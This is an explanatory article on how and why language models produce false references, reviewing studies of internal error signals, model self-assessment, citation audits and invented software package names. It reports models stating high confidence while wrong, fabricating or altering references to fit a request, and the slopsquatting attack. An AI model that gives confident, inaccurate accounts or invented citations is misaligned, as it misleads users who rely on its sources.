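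The tests differed in task as well as subject, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the finance test, models classified the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code test, they judged whether a program had a security flaw. A wrong answer on either is a misjudgement, which has little in common with an invented birthday. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that these fields share a style of reasoning, but both tests were multiple choice, so the format might explain the better transfer. Some comparisons relied on very few examples, in one case 26.

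Transfer looks better when all the questions ask for facts. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using trivia, biomedical and web-search questions. A classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions and 0.72 on the web-search questions. Every other combination tested was also better than chance, though some only modestly.

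Their results give less support to the idea that particular neurons are responsible. They identified 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across the three sets, and the activity of 19 of these closely tracked that of neurons outside the selected group. When the activity of several neurons rises and falls together, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data therefore gave noticeably different neurons, and no neuron appeared in all three sets. The network contains information that predicts errors, but that information is spread over many neurons, and many other short lists of neurons would also have worked.

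Changing the neurons also had little effect on accuracy. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the ones they had found in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Cavus and colleagues found a small but statistically significant drop in accuracy. On trivia, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% when they switched the neurons off, and to 48.2% when they switched off random neurons in the same layers. They counted refusals as incorrect, so the model may have declined to answer more often rather than made more errors. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones on compliance, because Gao and colleagues measured whether models went along with a user, not whether their answers were right.

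References allow a more specific test, because a single reference can be right in one detail and wrong in another. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-32B generate references from memory, and trained a separate classifier on the model's internal activity for each detail, such as the authors or the title. Each classifier distinguished correct from incorrect versions of its own detail with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92, but performed close to chance on the other details, at 0.46 to 0.59.

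Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has no shared signal for a faulty reference. That may be right, but a classifier trained on people's names could also fail on titles because the text is different. The classifier for author names was already accurate in the network's early layers, with an AUROC of at least 0.89 throughout. It may have succeeded partly by learning which names tend to appear in wrong references, which requires no signal of doubt in the model. Even so, they report that suppressing neurons linked to errors in particular details made references more accurate, while suppressing random neurons did not.

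### Can a model predict whether it will be right?

Other researchers have trained or asked models to judge their own answers. The best-known early study, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. It showed each model its own answer to a question and measured the probability the model gave to that answer being true. The largest model separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, and did better after seeing several of its other attempts at the same question. But the models tended to overestimate how likely their own answers were to be true.

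The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. This worked well on the kind of question used in training. Models trained only on trivia could also partly tell which mathematics and programming problems they would solve, although the probabilities they gave for these were poorly calibrated. The predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when the researchers added a document containing the answer.

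Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model might learn to predict its own success by judging how hard a question is in general. Anyone can guess that most people know the capital of France and few know an obscure computer scientist's birthday, without knowing anything about the person answering. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability but different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. They describe a related effect as small.

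*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a later comparison, found no such advantage. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting which of Llama's answers were right. If Llama had useful private information about its own state, it would be expected to do better than Qwen. A stronger model's general knowledge might have outweighed a small advantage of this kind, so the researchers also compared the models more fairly by testing predictions made without seeing the answer. They again found little evidence of special self-knowledge.

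A model's judgement of an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, they gave the user's version a probability near zero but their own version as much as 60%. The models could apparently recognise these errors, but their confidence in their own versions didn't reflect that. In general, their confidence in right and wrong answers hardly differed.

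*Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that models can often tell questions they are likely to get right from uncertain ones, but that they do this less well on unfamiliar material and problems that need a lot of reasoning. Open mathematical problems combine both difficulties. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis and asked it to estimate its chance of resolving each one. It estimated 62% on average and resolved about 10% of them.

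The model's estimates for the open conjectures had an average Brier penalty of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time, or the roughly 0.09 by always stating 10%. It made these estimates before any proof existed to check, so they may be weak evidence of how well it can judge a finished answer.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a much narrower task, identifying a teenager's writing, and found a similar problem. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. The least accurate and most confident model also wrote detailed explanations of its own mistakes, so a fluent account of an error isn't good evidence that a model can detect the error.

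### From a signal to awareness

Sometimes an internal signal controls the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, and Gemma 27B, in the experiment described earlier, mostly abstained when its confidence was low. At other times, the signal is too weak, responds to the wrong thing or has no effect. Karpathy's name activated the features for a known answer, although the model had none, and the smaller Gemma 2 model's answers labelled entities as known when its network marked them as unknown.

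These signals do not show that a model is aware it is guessing. A network could produce all of them by learning which names, topics and kinds of question tend to go with correct answers. Lindsey and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and say it is unclear whether the mechanism in Claude reflects a deeper awareness of its own knowledge. Qwen could also predict Llama's errors without access to Llama's internal state, which supports this explanation.

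The evidence of awareness would be stronger if a model's statements about its certainty followed a signal specific to its own knowledge, and changed when researchers changed that signal. The yes-or-no questions to Gemma come closest to such a test, but the effect was slight. Even a clear effect would not show whether the model experiences anything like doubt, or whether giving an answer that conflicts with the signal is dishonest.

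The evidence about current frontier models is harder to interpret because the tests described here measured only the confidence those models stated. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra may have had no internal signal that it would fail on most of the conjectures, or it may have had one that didn't affect the probabilities it gave.

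## Why do exact references fail so visibly?

A reference packs half a dozen exact details into a line or two, and anyone with a library catalogue can check them. A model can get several of them right and still send its reader to the wrong place. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was writing from memory, without search. The paper is real and has more than 12,000 citations:

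| Part | Published reference | GPT-4.1's version |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Lewis, Perez, Piktus and others, ending with Kiela | The same first six names, ending with Riedel |
| Year | 2020 | 2023 |
| Title | Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks | The same |
| Venue | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics |
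| Volume | 33 | 11 |
| Pages | 9459–9474 | 945–963 |

GPT-4.1 got the title and the first six authors right, but the year and all the details of where the paper was published were wrong. Nothing in the reference looks odd, because the journal exists and publishes this kind of work, and the numbers are plausible. The false first page number, 945, matches the first three digits of the true one, which may be a trace of the real reference or a coincidence.

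### How guessable is each part?

A model can get a detail right because the topic makes it predictable, or because that exact detail came up many times in training. Some parts of a reference are easier to predict from the topic than others, and some appear more often in training.

A paper about retrieval-augmented generation will probably have that phrase in its title, but many titles would fit. People repeat the exact title wherever they discuss the paper, on blogs and course pages as well as in reference lists. Authors are harder to predict from a topic. The first author's name appears often because people write "Lewis et al.", while the other names appear mainly in full reference lists.

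The year is the easiest part to guess, because research on a given method tends to cluster in a few years. Each field also has a limited number of well-known venues (journals and conferences), but the wrong one can be as plausible as the right one. For example, the models tested in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* sometimes confused *Physical Review A* with *Physical Review Letters*.

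A volume number often follows from the venue and the year, because many journals add one volume a year. Page numbers are far less predictable. A model can't infer from a paper's topic that it starts on page 9459, and its starting page appears almost nowhere except in full references to the paper.

The last part of a reference, not shown in the table above, is an identifier such as a DOI (digital object identifier), a registered string that leads to one publication. Its opening digits identify who registered it and recur across many papers, but the rest can be nearly arbitrary. One wrong character leads to another work or to nothing. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model reconstruct the records of 50 publications. The model left the DOI blank for 38 of them and gave a wrong one for the other 12.

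Page numbers and DOIs are therefore much like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Those of a well-known paper aren't singletons, though, because many reference lists repeat them.

Measured accuracy only partly fits this account. Chen and colleagues had nine open models write 108,000 computer science references from memory. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B for five references at a time, it got 46% of the titles right, 43% of the years, 40% of the venues and 16% of the author lists. Of these four fields, every model was least accurate on author lists.

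The low figure for authors may partly reflect how hard it is to get a whole list of names right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Its models got the first author's surname right in 90.7% of references, but all the surnames in only 79.6%. (These models could search the web, and the question had already given them the first author's name.)

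Qwen2.5-32B's DOI score of 55% is stranger, because it is higher than its title score. The other eight models scored between 13% and 39%. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen had memorised an unusual number of identifiers. Or the scoring may have been lenient. Their program looked up a reference by its DOI whenever the reference included one, so it may have accepted a real DOI that belonged to a different paper.

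### A plausible entry for every slot

A reference format puts the volume number and then the page numbers after the journal's title, so a model that has written the title will almost certainly write a number next, whether or not it has memorised the right one. GPT-4's false factors of 9791 arose in a similar way.

Dates show the same tendency. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the model usually filled in a publication's full date as 1 January of the year it appeared.

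Citation style seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues compared eight styles, including APA, Chicago and Vancouver, and found that the error rate for a given field differed by less than 4 percentage points between any two styles, with no statistically significant differences. All eight styles need much the same information, and changing the punctuation doesn't make that information easier to supply.

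Requiring an entry in every field of a reference can cause further problems. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Niimi told the models to fill in every field, including volume, number and pages, and to add no explanation. The request was deliberately difficult, because much of the best-known work in these areas appeared at conferences or as preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

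Niimi ran each model with reasoning and with little or none. Each column of the table covers 250 references:

| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper or preprint, presented as such | 75% | 13% | 66% | 26% |
| Conference paper or preprint, presented as a journal article | 5% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
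| No such paper | 8% | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| Real paper with every detail right, whatever its type | 56% | 66% | 63% | 49% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly named conference papers they could recall, despite the restriction to journals. With reasoning, they followed the restriction more often, but they also presented some conference papers as journal articles. For example, the paper on Autoformer, a forecasting method, appeared on pages 22419–22430 of a conference's proceedings. One model cited it as appearing in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and gave it a volume, an issue and pages 1–15.

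The models also invented papers to fit, such as "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", supposedly in the journal *IEEE Access*. Of the 57 references the models made up while reasoning, 25 were to surveys. A survey's title is easy to make up because "a review" or "a survey" can follow the name of almost any topic.

Niimi concludes that this trade-off is a fundamental limitation of reasoning, but results from two models are weak evidence for that. Reasoning also increased the share of GPT-5.2's references that were accurate in every detail. The results show that a model may alter a detail it probably knows when the true one doesn't fit the request, but not how often this happens when a user lets it leave details blank or would accept a conference paper.

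### From correct details to a correct reference

A reference with many parts can easily be wrong somewhere even if each part is usually right. Suppose a model gets the title right 90% of the time, the authors 85%, the year and the venue 80% each, and the pages 50%. If an error in one field has no bearing on errors in the others, the share of references that are right throughout is

$$0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.24$$

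Only about 24% of the references would be wholly correct, although the average field is right 77% of the time.

If we don't assume the errors are independent, these accuracies could produce any share of fully correct references from 0% to 50%. The share can't be above 50% because half of the references have the wrong pages, and it would be 0% if every reference had at least one error.

In practice, errors tend to occur in the same references, partly because a model is much more accurate about some papers than others. Suppose half of the references are to famous papers, for which the model always gets the first four fields right and gets the pages right 90% of the time. For the obscure half, its accuracies on the five fields are 80%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 10%. The averages are the same as before. But even if errors are independent within each half, about 90% of the famous references and 2% of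 the obscure ones will be entirely correct, or about 46% overall.

One wrong detail can also lead to another. GPT-4.1 dated a paper in *Communications of the ACM* to 2023 and placed it in volume 66. The closest real paper appeared in 2020, in volume 63. The journal adds a volume each year, so volume 66 does match 2023. The model seems to have applied the journal's numbering correctly to the wrong year.

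Chen and colleagues' figures show that the errors can be far from independent. If Qwen2.5-32B's errors were independent, multiplying its five accuracies would give the share of its references that were entirely correct. The product is 0.7%, but the actual share was 10.5%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* scored nine fields, and the product of their accuracies is about 18%, but 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. This comparison is rough because not every field applies to every paper. In that study, the DOI was wrong in 98% of the cases where the venue was wrong, although only about a quarter of all DOIs were wrong.

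The study attributes such clusters to models retrieving the details of a different paper, but it found that this clearly happened in only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references. It also counted missing details as errors, so some of the clustering must come from references where a model left out several fields.

### Niimi's hundred references

Niimi's 2025 experiment centers on the idea that models recall famous papers better. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, such as diffusion models and vision transformers. The instructions listed the fields to fill in and told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure. They did not allow explanations, so the model had no way to indicate that it couldn't produce a fifth paper.

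Niimi then searched for all 100 papers on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had at least one detail wrong, four times as many as the 17 that matched no known paper.

Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a reference appeared in GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used the cited paper's citation count as a stand-in. To measure how closely each reference matched a real paper's, Niimi used a program that converted the model's version and the true one into lists of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means a perfect match. A reference with many errors can still score high. One with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages scored 0.798.

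Fidelity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \,\ln(\text{citations})$$

This gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2, so a hundred extra citations raise the figure far more for an obscure paper than for a famous one.

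Niimi also identified two citation thresholds. At the lower one, about 90 citations, a fitted S-shaped curve passes halfway between the lowest and highest similarity in the sample. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model begins to shift from making up details to recalling them. Niimi set the upper threshold at about 1,200 because the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references had 1,248 citations. Above this level, according to Niimi, the model reproduces references almost word for word.

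The upper threshold looks less firm than that description suggests. Niimi gives four examples of faulty references, all to papers that had more than 2,600 citations, including the one by Lewis and others. In this sample, a high citation count made an accurate reference more likely but didn't guarantee one.

The 68 corrupted references also suggest an order in which the model learns the parts of a reference. Titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. One would expect this order if people give titles and first authors wherever they mention a paper, but give the other details only in full references.

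The year didn't fit the pattern, because its accuracy had almost no correlation with the citation count (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active, rather than recalling it. That would be surprising, since a phrase such as "Lewis et al., 2020" repeats the year alongside the first author.

The design of the experiment may explain some of this result. Niimi asked for recent papers and showed the model a sample entry dated 2023, and all four printed faulty references are dated 2023, so the model may have been adapting the year to the request. A paper can also appear online as a preprint in one year and in a journal in the next. Niimi counted a year as correct only if it matched exactly, whereas *CiteAudit* allows for the normal gap between a preprint and its final version. The analysis also left out the 15 fully correct references,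 all of which had the right year.

The sample was small and covered one model and English-language papers in one field. The correlation uses 81 papers, although 15 and 68 add up to 83. Niimi collected the citation counts in October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so they include citations that can't have been in that data. The general trend is still credible, since *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* also found higher accuracy for much-cited papers, in medicine and physics as well as computer science. But there is little reason to expect the thresholds of 90 and 1,200 to hold for other models or fields.

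### Real parts in a false reference

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can consist mostly of real parts. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One reference it gave was to a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10.

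There is no such article, but Niimi found likely sources for several of its parts:

- Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real marketing researchers who published a paper together in 2007. GPT-4.1 gave both of them the wrong initials.
- "RFM and CLV: Using" is how the title of a real 2005 paper begins, but it continues with "iso-value curves" and has three different authors.
- The journal is real.

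Each part is a reasonable continuation of what comes before it. The surnames belong to marketing researchers, the start of the title fits the topic, and the journal publishes articles on customer data. The model could have produced the whole reference even if no document contained it. But Niimi matched the parts to real papers by resemblance, and nobody has traced how the model produced them.

This example differs from Claude's answer about Karpathy, which named a real paper by other people. It is also more falsely reassuring than pure invention, because searching for the first two surnames or the journal would turn up genuine results. Only a search for the full title would reveal the problem.

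Models can mix up very famous papers too. GPT-4.1 cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow is the first author of "Generative adversarial nets" (2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (2020), and the false title seems to combine his work with a survey of the subject by other researchers. Niimi counted the reference as a corrupted version of the 2020 paper, which has 19,612 citations, but another checker might have called it fabricated.

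Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it to a Hopfield network, an early model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into one that matches none of them. Niimi offers this as an analogy, not as proof of what happens inside GPT-4.1. If the analogy holds, more repetition in training won't always help, because it may also strengthen the model's memory of the papers it confuses with the right one.

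### Failing often and failing visibly

False references are so well known because models often get references wrong and because these mistakes are unusually easy to prove.

A reference has to give exact details, such as the year, the page numbers and the last author, and each one is either right or wrong. A sentence about a paper can be less exact. For example, a model might write that Lewis and colleagues proposed, around 2020, that a language model should look up documents before it answers. Many other wordings would also be acceptable, and the sentence would still be roughly right if the model thought the paper came out in 2021. The model wouldn't need to know the page numbers or the last author to write it.

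A reference sometimes has more than one correct form. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* found that 134 of 997 papers existed as both a published version and a preprint, and in quantum computing the share was 45%. A fair checker has to accept the details of either version, but each field still has only one or two correct values, which publishers' databases record.

Errors in ordinary prose are harder to count than errors in references. To check a claim that a method "quickly became influential", a reader would have to decide what counts as quick and as influential, and two careful readers might disagree. A model could make just as many mistakes in its summaries as in its references without anyone noticing. That false references are well known is therefore weak evidence that models are less accurate on references than on other obscure facts. A better test would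 compare a model's accuracy on references and on other facts that were equally rare in the training text.

Readers can miss an error in a reference that is mostly right, even when the error is easy to check. Niimi therefore expects altered references to be more dangerous than invented ones. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 100 false citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, so the conference's reviewers had missed them.

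### Other strings that have to be exact

A writer who uses quotation marks claims to give the exact words. A model could fairly report that LeCun thinks fixing language models would require a redesign, but it would be misquoting him if it put that wording in quotation marks. Models probably reproduce famous lines well and reconstruct obscure ones in plausible wording, as they do with titles, but Niimi's experiment didn't test this.

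Legal citations resemble academic references even more closely. *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), refers to page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports*. A citation with one wrong digit would lead to another case or to the middle of one. Niimi predicts that models will recall often-repeated precedents better than obscure ones, and suggests that a model asked for a binding precedent might present a lower court's ruling as a Supreme Court decision. Both ideas are reasonable extensions of the work on academic papers, but neither experiment included legal cases.

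Systems that can search the web still make up some of the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 220,000 addresses cited by models and research agents. Between 5% and 18% didn't work, depending on the system. A dead link may once have been real, so Callison-Burch also looked for each address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% had no record there and had probably never existed, although some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

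Software package names are shorter than any of these. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, had five models write almost 200,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist.

In an earlier study of 2024 models, the average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models appear to have improved a lot, but Churilov tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov also used stricter checks, which made the rates about a fifth lower than in an earlier version of the same work. The earlier version had, for example, counted some correct names as inventions because the code that loads a package sometimes uses a different name from the one in the registry.

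These rates are far lower than the error rates for references written from memory, partly because a package name is a single field, so there are fewer ways to get it wrong. Code also mentions popular packages often, which gives a model many chances to learn their names.

All five models made up the same 104 package names, and 54 of these were one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far. Either way, the errors would resemble the false marketing reference, in which familiar parts formed something that didn't exist.

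A programmer normally notices a false package name at once, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name and put harmful code behind it, an attack known as slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, and the programmer sees no error. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and that at least one of the resulting packages contained malware.

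## How often do models invent references, with and without search?

Early versions of ChatGPT often invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Only about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

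Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten later models on a much larger scale. They wrote 69,557 references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence, without being able to search. A program then looked for each reference in three scholarly databases. The table shows how often it found no match under the strict rule that Naser uses for the main results, and under a looser one:

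| Model | References | No match, strict rule | No match, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
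| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser calls the strict figures hallucination rates, but they are a poor measure of how often the models invented papers because the strict rule also rejects many references to real papers.

### What counts as a match

The program scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for words its title shared with a real title, up to 20 for the authors and up to 20 for the year. The strict rule required 80 points and the looser rule 65.

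If a model cites a real paper with the right authors and year but leaves off the last four words of a ten-word title, the reference scores 36 + 20 + 20 = 76, and the strict rule counts it as hallucinated. A reference with the right title and year scores 80 and passes, even if all the authors are wrong.

To test the program, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references. It classified as real all 75 that scored at least 80, 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 (10.7%) that scored below 65. If some of the references counted as hallucinated are real, the published rates are too high, though Naser concludes that the rates are conservative.

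The 10.7% also understates how often the strict rule flags real papers, because it comes only from references that scored below 65. The rule also rejects references that scored between 65 and 79. These make up 58% of everything it flagged, and nearly all of those sampled were real. Applying the two sample results to the full totals suggests that about 60% of the flagged references were to real papers. On that estimate, about 17% of all the references pointed to a paper that doesn't exist, compared with the 42% that the strict rule flagged. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and another language model checked them.

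Most of the difference is probably corrupted references, and Naser also describes distortion, rather than invention, as the main way these models fail.

The choice of rule also changes comparisons between models. Under the strict rule, GPT-5-mini's rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, but under the looser rule it is only about 7 points lower. A newer model may also be no better at references than the one it replaces. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 by 8 points under the strict rule and about 4 points under the looser one.

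### References from memory and from lists

Naser's totals combine two tasks. In one, a model had to list at least eight papers on a topic from memory. In the other, it was given a list of candidate papers and had to choose five, whose details it could copy from the list.

The models did much worse from memory. Under the strict rule, 74.1% of the references had no match when Naser asked for recent advances from 2020 to 2025, and 55.0% had no match when Naser asked for the most important and influential papers. These figures can't cover all 69,557 references, because the overall rate of 42% is lower than both.

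The published counts imply that each model received about 600 prompts of each type. If the models always chose five papers from the lists, about 30,000 references came from lists and 39,000 from memory. About 65% of the references from memory were unmatched, which would account for some 25,000 of the 29,028 unmatched references. The remaining 4,000 or so would come from the lists, a much lower error rate. Including the list prompts therefore makes the rates in the table too low for references recalled from memory, although the strict rule makes them too high as a measure of invention.

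This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which gave far fewer references than most of the other models. By the same reasoning, about 3,000 of its 3,555 references came from lists, so it gave less than one reference per prompt from memory. Its low rate of invented references may mainly show that it copied accurately and seldom tried to recall papers. Seldom trying could still be good behaviour, because the instructions told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but it wouldn't show that GPT-5-mini remembers references better than the others.

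The gap between recent and influential work is more reliable, because both figures come from the same task. Every model did worse on recent work than on influential work, by 12 to 24 percentage points, as one would expect if recent papers appear less often in training text. The unmatched rate also varied by subject. Across both tasks, it was 26.6% for artificial intelligence and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and others in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

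### Do models invent references only when asked?

Naser also asked the models to explain each topic, with instructions not to cite specific papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 replies contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that the fault is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", but this test doesn't show what the models would have done without that instruction.

Even a fairer test couldn't support such a strong conclusion. If a model never volunteers references but gets half of them wrong when a user asks for some, it wrote them because of the request, but that doesn't explain why they were false. A model that knew the papers, or said when it didn't, could answer the same request without inventing any.

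The wording of the request can affect how many references are wrong. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims about concepts. Thirty-six documents are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that not asking for references can leave errors that are harder to see.

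### When a model has to answer

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references on an area of computer science. The prompt left the models almost no way to decline, because it prohibited an empty list and any text besides the references, even an apology. The researchers extracted about 332,000 references, and their program found no matching title for 50.3% of them.

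The rates varied widely:

| Model | References with no matching title |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | 94.9% |

These figures are less likely than Naser's to count real papers as invalid, because Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid. But their program compared only titles, so it would have accepted a reference with the right title but the wrong authors, journal or year. The share of references with at least one error must therefore be higher.

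The prompt may have caused some of the errors, because it named an example paper in each area and asked for related references. In artificial intelligence, none of Grok's references were valid, and manual checks showed that it had pieced most of them together from the example. The researchers describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often references are invalid in everyday use, where people usually want a source for a particular argument.

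The models again did worst on recent work. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The average invalid rate also varied by field, from 28.8% for research on computation and language to 80.2% for digital libraries.

Neither audit covers the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Naser left out models specialised for reasoning and very large ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and the thirteen models in *GhostCite* all came out in 2025 or earlier. The newest models may do much better or decline more often, but we can't infer from their scores on general factual questions how many of their references exist.

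### Does agreement between answers help?

A model tends to repeat a reference it has learned, while the references it invents vary between attempts. Suppose a model gives a particular real paper in 80% of its attempts at a question, and a particular invented one in 1%. The real paper has about a 90% chance of appearing in at least two of three attempts, and the invented one has about a 0.03% chance.

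Xu and colleagues calculated a stability score for each model by dividing the number of different titles by the total number of references and subtracting the result from 1. If 120 references contain 60 different titles, the score is 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones. The papers that came up most often were famous, such as Lewis and others' paper on retrieval-augmented generation.

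Naser measured how well agreement works as a filter:

| Where the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of three attempts by the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three attempts by the same model | 88.9% |

Naser calls the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% a 5.8-fold improvement. A user would usually gain less, because a model's least reliable titles are those that no other model gave. Across the whole audit, 58% of references matched a real work before any filtering.

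The list prompts may also make the filter look better than it is. Models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree without recalling anything. If the figures include those choices, they overstate how well agreement works for references written from memory.

Agreement between models also favours famous papers. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% were real, and the filter would discard them even though some could be what a researcher in a narrow field needs. Models can also produce the same invention, and all five of Churilov's models produced the same 104 false package names. A reference that passes the filter can still have the wrong pages or fail to support the claim.

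Naser also trained a program to detect unmatched references from their form, without looking them up. The unmatched references tended to have fewer authors, and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the matched ones. The program had an average AUROC of 0.83 on references from models it hadn't been trained on, so it could help decide which references to check first.

Simply asking a language model whether a reference is real worked badly. Xu and colleagues gave their thirteen models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The test was hard because the references came from published papers, so the invalid ones had already got past reviewers.

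### What search changes

A search tool can supply the details that a model doesn't remember. Suppose a user asks for a full reference to the paper by Lewis and others. The model writes a query. A search program runs it and adds the results to the model's input, typically titles, web addresses and extracts from pages. The model then selects a result that seems to fit, may open the page, and writes the reference.

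Search puts the true title and year in the input, which makes the right tokens far more probable. But the model still writes the reference one token at a time, and usually no program checks it against the page.

A model that uses search can still get a reference wrong at each step. A vague query may not find the paper, and the pages it does find may leave out the volume or page numbers. The model may select a preprint instead of the published version, or a different paper with a similar title. Even with the right page in its input, it may write a detail from memory that conflicts with the page, or add one that the page doesn't give.

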